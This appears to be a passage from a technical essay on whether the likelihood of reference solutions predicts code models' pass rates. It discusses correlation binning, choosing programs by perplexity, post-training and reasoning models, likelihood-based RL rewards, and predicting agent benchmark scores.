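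However, the lack of correlation among repeated answers does not apply to reference solutions. Zenn and Geiping compared different programs under the same model and prompt, whereas a researcher who uses a reference solution to compare prompts or checkpoints keeps the program fixed and changes the prompt or the model. Probability could still be useful for that comparison even if it does not distinguish a model's correct programs from its incorrect ones.

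### What binning does to a correlation

The nearly perfect correlation on MATH500 is also partly due to how Zenn and Geiping calculated it. They sorted the answers by log-probability, divided them into ten equal groups, averaged the log-probability and accuracy in each group, and correlated the ten pairs of averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, which makes the correlation larger.

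Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 programs by log-probability into ten bins of 100, and the number that pass rises evenly from 41 in the least probable bin to 59 in the most probable. If the bins are evenly spaced in log-probability, the correlation between a bin's average log-probability and its pass rate is 1. Across the 1,000 individual programs, the correlation between log-probability and passing is only about 0.11. Log-probability is a very weak predictor of whether any one of these programs will pass, even though it predicts the pass rate of a large group well.

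In *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient*, Rusakov (2022) binned 300 simulated data points that were scattered widely around a sloping line. This greatly increased the correlation but left the slope almost unchanged. The slope is therefore a better guide to the size of an effect when researchers bin their data.

Binning also leaves only ten points, and ten pairs of unrelated numbers will by chance have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations without bins. These showed the same pattern across benchmarks but were less extreme, so binning made the relationship look stronger than it was but did not create it.

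Program length is another possible explanation, since harder problems often need longer answers, which have lower total log-probabilities. But dividing the log-probabilities by length made little difference to the rank correlations across problems.

### Does the correlation grow as models improve?

Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation across problems tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. Over all combinations of model, method and benchmark, this correlation and accuracy were correlated at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. They conclude that a model may already need to be fairly accurate before it can improve by training on its own most probable answers.

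These two figures have the same pooling problem, this time across benchmarks. The points in the chart cluster by benchmark, and the eight methods give similar results for the same model and benchmark, so the points are far from independent. Differences between benchmarks could account for much of the trend, so the figures do not show that a model's correlation on HumanEval will rise as it gets better at HumanEval.

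Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report results in *Functional Entropy* that suggest the opposite for code. They had five models write one program for each of 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and tested how well different confidence scores separated correct programs from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for the average (geometric mean) token probability and for the probability of the least likely token.

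| Model | Problems solved | Average token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.580 | 0.762 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.729 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 0.757 | 0.738 |

The average worked worst for the most accurate model. The least likely token predicted correctness much better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would make sense if its few failures came from single bad choices in otherwise predictable programs. Because there was only one program per problem, all these figures measure differences between problems.

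*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) also finds that averaging over the whole text hides the tokens that matter, because it mixes opposite signals from code and comments. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy on code tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.716, while entropy on comment tokens scored 0.375. The comment score is below 0.5, which means that programs with more uncertain comments were correct more often.

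Bouchard and colleagues got their best scores on LiveCodeBench by comparing several programs rather than using the probability of a single text. For each problem, they sampled ten more programs and used another model to label which of them would behave like the original. The share labeled as equivalent had an AUROC between 0.826 and 0.867. This method is less sensitive to style because it counts differently written programs together if they do the same thing.

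### Why the most probable program can be wrong

A model can solve a problem most of the time and still give its highest probability to a wrong program. Suppose it spreads 0.8 of its probability evenly over 100 correct programs and puts the other 0.2 on a single wrong one. Its pass rate is 80%, but the wrong program is 25 times as probable as any correct one. If the reference is one of the 100, the reference share is 1%.

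Methods that favour probable answers do badly here. Power sampling with α = 2 lowers the pass rate from 80% to 14%, and α = 4 lowers it to 0.03%. Best-of-N also returns the wrong program almost every time once N is large.

Zenn and Geiping give a formula that covers the general case. Applied to the pass rate on one problem, it is

change in pass rate per unit of α = Cov(passes, log P(y | x))

where "passes" is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and the covariance is taken over programs drawn by power sampling at the current α. Raising α therefore helps only if the correct programs for that problem tend to be more probable than the wrong ones. A correlation between different problems contributes nothing. This explains how log-probability can predict success across a benchmark while methods that seek out probable answers bring no reliable gain.

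### Choosing one program from many

A programmer without tests may want to sample many programs and keep the one most likely to work. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tried using the model's own probabilities to choose, with a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token from 100 samples raised this to 44.5%. At least one of the 100 passed on 77.5% of problems, so choosing by probability achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. Choosing by total log-probability, which favours short programs, could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

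In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on decompilation, the task of recovering source code from a compiled program. They sampled 100 C programs for each input and picked the one with the lowest perplexity. The inputs came from a C version of HumanEval and from ExeBench, a set of functions from GitHub. The models received either assembly code or a rough reconstruction by the conventional decompiler Ghidra. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which the chosen program passed its tests, excluding inputs for which no sample compiled.

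| Benchmark and input | Random choice | Lowest perplexity | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Ghidra | 68.2 | 73.3 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0 | 55.0 | 80.4 |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5 | 70.4 | 86.8 |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4 | 65.1 | 75.7 |

Choosing by perplexity was clearly better than choosing at random in three of the four cases, but still far from the best possible choice. In the fourth case, ExeBench with Ghidra input, the gain of 0.9 points was within the noise.

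These gains may be compatible with the near-zero correlations that Zenn and Geiping found among repeated answers, because the studies sampled at different temperatures. Zenn and Geiping used a temperature of 0.25, so all the answers were already fairly probable. Chen and colleagues used 0.8, and Mächtle and colleagues mixed temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures produce more programs with unlikely mistakes, and perplexity can filter those programs out. Sampling at a low temperature may therefore provide some of the gain over random choice. Decompilation also differs from writing new code, because the compiled program determines much of the source code.

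Choosing by average log-probability also has a weakness, because a model can raise the average by repeating itself. Suppose a correct 60-token program has a perplexity of 1.2. If the model adds 1,000 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999, the perplexity of the whole output falls to 1.01. The output gets a better score, but the added text doesn't improve the program and may break it.

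Running the programs can work far better than comparing their probabilities when some correct inputs and outputs are available. On ExeBench, Mächtle and colleagues selected programs by how they ran and reached 86.3% with Ghidra input and 75.4% with assembly, both within half a point of the best possible choice. On HumanEval, the same method did worse than perplexity, at 70.8% and 51.8%.

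## Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Programmers rarely use a model that has only been trained to predict the next token. Developers usually also train it on example answers to requests (instruction tuning), and often then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This post-training can raise the pass rate while making the reference solution less likely. Many current models also write out their reasoning before their code, so the probability of the reference solution depends on that reasoning.

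### How a better model can make the reference less likely

Since P(r | x) = p × s, the reference becomes less likely whenever the reference share s falls by a larger factor than the pass rate p rises. Suppose post-training raises the pass rate on a problem from 0.20 to 0.80 but lowers the share from 0.10 to 0.001. The probability of the reference falls from 0.02 to 0.0008, and the perplexity of a 60-token reference rises from 1.07 to 1.13.

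Small habits of style can lower the share this much. If a tuned model adds a comment at each of five places with probability 0.8, the likelihood of a reference without comments is multiplied by 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, even though comments don't affect the test results. Tuned models also tend to introduce their code with an explanation. The software that runs the tests discards it, but P(r | x) counts only answers that start with the code. A fair score has to place the reference after the explanation and average over the explanations the model could write.

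Post-training can also concentrate a model's probability on a few solutions. Suppose a model gives each of ten correct programs a probability of 2%, so its pass rate is 20%. After training, it gives one of them 81% and the other nine 1% each, for a pass rate of 90%. The reference's probability rises 40-fold if it is the favoured program and halves if it is any of the other nine. Averaged over all ten possible references, the negative log-likelihood gets worse, from 3.91 to 4.17 nats.

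Instruction tuning can also make a model more confident in wrong programs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two code models before and after tuning. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and their entropy fell by about half. The added confidence did not help separate passing programs from failing ones. Tuning improved this separation for DeepSeekCoder, but only from below chance to an AUROC of about 0.57. These figures describe the models' own programs, so the comparison does not show how tuning affected the likelihood of reference solutions.

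### AlphaCode's loss and solve rate

Few studies of code report both the likelihood of correct solutions and the pass rate during post-training. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), an early example, describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. The researchers fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on human solutions to contest problems. After about 50,000 training steps, the loss on solutions to unseen problems began to rise, while the loss on the training data kept falling. The share of unseen problems that the system solved kept improving well past that point, although developers usually take this pattern as a sign of overfitting and stop training. For this measurement, the system generated 1,024 programs per problem and could submit ten of them.

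The researchers' dataset has many solutions per problem, and they suggest that the model moved probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, as in the example of ten programs. They did not test this. The average loss could also have risen because the model became very confident in wrong programs on a few problems, without solving fewer problems overall. Measuring the loss separately for typical and unusual solutions would help distinguish the two explanations.

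The result comes from an early training run, and the fine-tuning used ordinary next-token prediction, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect in today's models. In Bunel and colleagues' Karel experiments, reinforcement learning reduced exact matches. That training is closer to current practice, but exact matches are a cruder measure than likelihood. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) evaluates code models at several stages of instruction tuning. Scoring reference solutions at the same stages would show directly how the two measures diverge.

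### When a model reasons before it writes code

A reasoning model first writes a text z, in which it works on the problem, and then its program. The probability of the reference is therefore an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

P(r | x) = average over z of P(r | x, z)

Nobody can add up all these texts, so researchers sample N of them, place the reference after each one and average the results:

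estimated P(r | x) = (1/N) × Σ P(r | x, zᵢ)

The identity P(r | x) = p × s still holds if the pass rate also covers the whole process, from reasoning to finished program. Scoring the reference directly after the prompt, without reasoning first, would measure the model in a mode that nobody uses.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. Suppose a model writes one of two equally likely reasoning texts. The reference solution has probability 0.5 after one and 0.0001 after the other.

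log of the average = log[(0.5 + 0.0001) / 2] ≈ −1.4

average of the logs = [log 0.5 + log 0.0001] / 2 ≈ −5.0

The model writes the reference about 25% of the time, which matches the first figure. The second corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%. For a 12-token reference, the perplexities would be 1.12 and 1.51. The average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average, and the gap grows as the reference's probability varies more between reasoning texts. The gap could be very large for code, because if a reasoning text already contains a draft of the program, the model will probably copy it. The reference then gets a probability near 1 if the draft matches it and near 0 if not.

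The log of the average is the right choice for comparison with a pass rate, but it reintroduces sampling noise. Suppose 1 in 100 reasoning texts leads to the reference's algorithm and gives the reference a probability of 0.5, while the rest give it a probability of 10^(−12). The true probability is 0.005. With 32 sampled texts, there is a 72% chance that none leads to that algorithm, in which case the estimate is 10^(−12).

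Most of the savings in computation also disappear. If each reasoning text has 5,000 tokens and each program has 60, sampling 32 reasoning texts takes 160,000 tokens, and generating the programs adds only 1,920. An evaluator who has tests might as well generate the programs and run the tests. The likelihood remains useful when there are no tests or when every sampled program fails.

### Success and perplexity after reinforcement learning

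The best measurements of this effect come from mathematics. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer, with training whose reward is the log-probability of the reference answer after the model's reasoning. The experiments train Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems with short answers. The table gives the success rate at temperature 1 and the perplexity of the reference answer.

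| Model and problems | Success before training | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward | Perplexity before training | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 10.8% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 67.29 | 13.87 | 2.21 |
| Qwen, MATH | 16.6% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 8.92 | 8.25 | 1.55 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 5.2% | 28.5% | 18.0% | 137.25 | 16.89 | 2.30 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 11.0% | 38.6% | 25.8% | 13.12 | 34.85 | 1.80 |

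In all four rows, the model trained on log-probability has much lower perplexity, but the model trained on correctness solves more problems. With greedy decoding, however, the two solve about the same number. On DeepScaleR, for instance, the two Qwen models reach 37.9% and 38.3%, although their perplexities differ by a factor of 19.

Style can explain little of this, because the answers are short and usually have one standard form. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute it to the logarithm in the reward. A correctness reward hardly distinguishes between giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it 0, so on problems the model fails, it can end up giving wrong answers high probability. A log-probability reward severely penalizes giving the right answer a probability near 0, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This lowers its perplexity but also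 makes it sample wrong answers more often at temperature 1. With code, differences in style would come on top of this effect.

Comparing each model with its untrained version gives a milder result. In three of the four rows, perplexity fell as success rose. In the fourth, Qwen on DeepScaleR, perplexity rose from 13.12 to 34.85 while greedy success rose from 14.0% to 38.3%.

Part of that rise may come from the perplexity calculation, which uses one reasoning text per problem and so averages the log-probabilities. With 32 texts per problem, the trained model's average log-probability per token improves from −3.55 to −2.38, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 10.8. The study gives no 32-text figure for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the reference answers became less likely. For the Qwen model trained on log-probability, using 32 texts made almost no difference (from −0.59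 to −0.56). A comparison based on one text per problem would therefore lower the first trained model's score much more than the Qwen model's.

### Reference likelihood as a reward

Developers became interested in such rewards because many subjects have no equivalent of a test suite. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, proposed a method called VeriFree:

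1. The model writes a reasoning text z for a question x.
2. The training program puts the reference answer r after it, in place of the model's own answer.
3. The reward is P(r | x, z).

If r is the only correct answer, this reward equals, on average, the reward for sampling an answer and checking it. It is also less noisy, because it replaces a random pass or fail with the probability of passing. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, VeriFree raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a second model judging correctness reached 47.0%.

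The probability of a whole answer shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the individual tokens. It criticises VeriFree as limited to answers shorter than seven tokens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, finds that RLPR's reward agreed with human judgements of general answers at an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a judging model and 0.61 for fixed rules. But it also finds that probability-based rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that allowing several equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly.

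VeriFree, RLPR and the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues were tested on mathematics, general questions or long written answers, and none of them reports results for writing programs. Paraphrases would be a bigger problem for code. Suppose one reasoning text leads to the reference, a list comprehension, with probability 0.001 and to a correct loop otherwise. Another leads to the reference with probability 0.3 and to a wrong program otherwise. VeriFree would give the second text 300 times the reward of the first, although its pass rate is 0.3 and the first text's is 1. Code usually has tests, which avoid this mistake, so developers have less reason to try these methods on it.

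A whole program is also so long that VeriFree's reward for it would be practically zero after almost any reasoning text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw this with long mathematical proofs, where the models learned nothing from the plain probability reward. The log-probability reward worked, but it shortened Qwen's reasoning from about 226 tokens to 5, including formatting. The resulting model predicted the proofs no better than one trained on them directly, without reasoning. Programs are longer than the short maths answers and shorter than many proofs, so it is unclear whether either result applies to them.

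Some methods try to pick out the informative part of a long reference. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies most across reasoning texts. In a program, this could give more weight to a comparison that depends on the chosen algorithm than to a closing bracket, which would be about equally likely after any reasoning text. But a variable name that the model picked while reasoning would also get a high weight.

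### Predicting later performance from a base model

Developers can avoid the shift in style by measuring likelihood before post-training and using it to predict performance afterwards. For this, they often score text written by a stronger model. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called rBridge, in which GPT-4o writes out its reasoning for each benchmark problem and a model with a billion parameters scores that text. Tokens count for more if GPT-4o assigned them a higher probability.

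Koh and colleagues paired checkpoints of the small model with checkpoints of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models that had received equal amounts of training. They then fitted curves to predict each larger model's benchmark score from the small model's likelihood. On average across six benchmarks, rBridge explained 87% of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's scores, compared with 49% for the likelihood of the benchmarks' own answers, though HumanEval was the only exception to this pattern.

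| What the small model is scored on | HumanEval variation explained, 13B | HumanEval variation explained, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pass@1 | 26% | 51% |
| Likelihood of the reference solutions | 69% | 76% |
| Likelihood of GPT-4o's reasoning, weighted (rBridge) | 65% | 68% |

Scoring the ordinary reference solution worked at least as well as scoring GPT-4o's reasoning, probably because HumanEval's references are already the kind of code found in training data, whereas some other benchmarks have answers in an unusual format. The fits follow one training recipe over time, so they don't show that likelihood can rank different recipes for code. Koh and colleagues also tested prediction after fine-tuning, but not on HumanEval, and they did not try the method on models that write long reasoning texts.

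In *Before They Can Solve*, a study from Nvidia, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to software agents, models that work on a code project over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. They wanted to predict how well ten base models would do on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. This benchmark uses tests to check models' fixes for real problems reported on GitHub. Running base models on it directly was little help. Five of the six they tried solved nothing, and the sixth solved 20.2%, but three of the others did better than it after post-training.

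The researchers instead recorded successful runs by much stronger agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each run to find the decisive step, the first after which the project passed its tests. They then gave each base model everything up to that point and measured its bits per byte on the strong agent's next action, excluding the fixed formatting of the agent's commands. In a second measure, each base model took over at the decisive step and had up to 32 attempts to finish the task.

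The table gives the rank correlation between several base-model scores and the post-trained models' performance on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The recorded runs came from a different benchmark, DeepSWE.

| Score of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a project) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
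| Bits per byte on the decisive action | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| pass@32 from the decisive step | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Bits per byte did far better than HumanEval scores, but the two differ in both task and measure. In the last two rows, which compare likelihood with sampling at the same point in the same runs, sampling did about as well on SWE-bench Verified and better on Terminal-Bench. Most of the gain over HumanEval therefore seems to come from using realistic agent tasks and giving the base model a head start. The advantage of likelihood is that it takes far less computation than letting each model finish the task and running the tests.

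With only ten models, a correlation of 0.96 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.99. The wide spread of post-trained scores, from 38.8% to 80.6%, also makes the models easier to rank, and each developer used its own post-training. To control for differences in post-training, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning. The models had 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte before fine-tuning and solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified afterward. Models with lower bits per byte solved more problems, as predicted, though three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

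Likelihood was less effective for distinguishing right actions from wrong ones. In another test, each base model chose between the strong agent's action and three alternatives that failed the tests. When the action with the lowest bits per byte was taken as the model's choice, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.67 with later performance on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation rose to 0.81 when the models saw all four options together and chose a letter, and to 0.87 when they could reason first. Yu and colleagues point out that a one-character difference can make an action fail while barely changing its bits per byte.

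### Many valid patches and many steps

A benchmark of repository tasks usually supplies a reference patch, the change a human programmer made to solve the problem, but an agent can pass the tests with a very different patch. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) measures this difference by comparing how many files, lines and functions agents and humans changed. A larger patch can differ in more ways, so the reference share will usually be much smaller than for a HumanEval function.

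An agent also builds its patch over several steps. It might search for a function name, open three files, edit one, run the tests and edit again. The likelihood of the patch as a single text ignores these steps. Scoring a recorded run includes them, but measures the likelihood of only one route among many. If an agent picks the recorded action half the time at each of 64 steps, the whole run has a probability of about 5 × 10^(−20), even if every other route also solves the task.

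Developers still use the loss on whole runs because weak agents solve too few tasks for pass rates to be informative. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare training data for models with 7 billion parameters, which solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting an improvement of one percentage point would take thousands of tasks, but the benchmark has only 500. The loss is much steadier because a recorded run averages about 47,000 tokens. The study acknowledges that a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model.

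Using only the decisive step reduces the problem, since most other steps mainly show how closely a model imitates the recorded agent. Yu and colleagues found that this raised the rank correlation from 0.92 to 0.96, though with ten models a gain of that size depends on how a few pairs of models are ordered. The score still depends on how one agent wrote the decisive edit, so a base model that has seen many runs by that agent may predict the edit well without being better at finding one itself. The method also needs successful runs, so it cannot use tasks that no available agent can solve.

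### Access to probabilities

An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens a model generates is not enough to score a reference solution. Koh and colleagues could use GPT-4o's confidence in its own reasoning as weights, but they computed the likelihoods with a small model that they ran themselves. Yu and colleagues likewise used open-weight base models.

Some interfaces might allow a slow workaround. If the user can supply the beginning of the model's answer and see the most probable next tokens, a program can feed in the reference one token at a time and look up each probability. A 60-token reference takes 60 requests, and the method fails if any reference token is missing from the returned list. For a reasoning model, the user must also be able to supply the reasoning text, which is impossible if the provider hides it.

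A user without access to probabilities can still sample programs and count how many match the reference exactly. For long programs, no sample would ever match, but the user could run the same samples against the tests.
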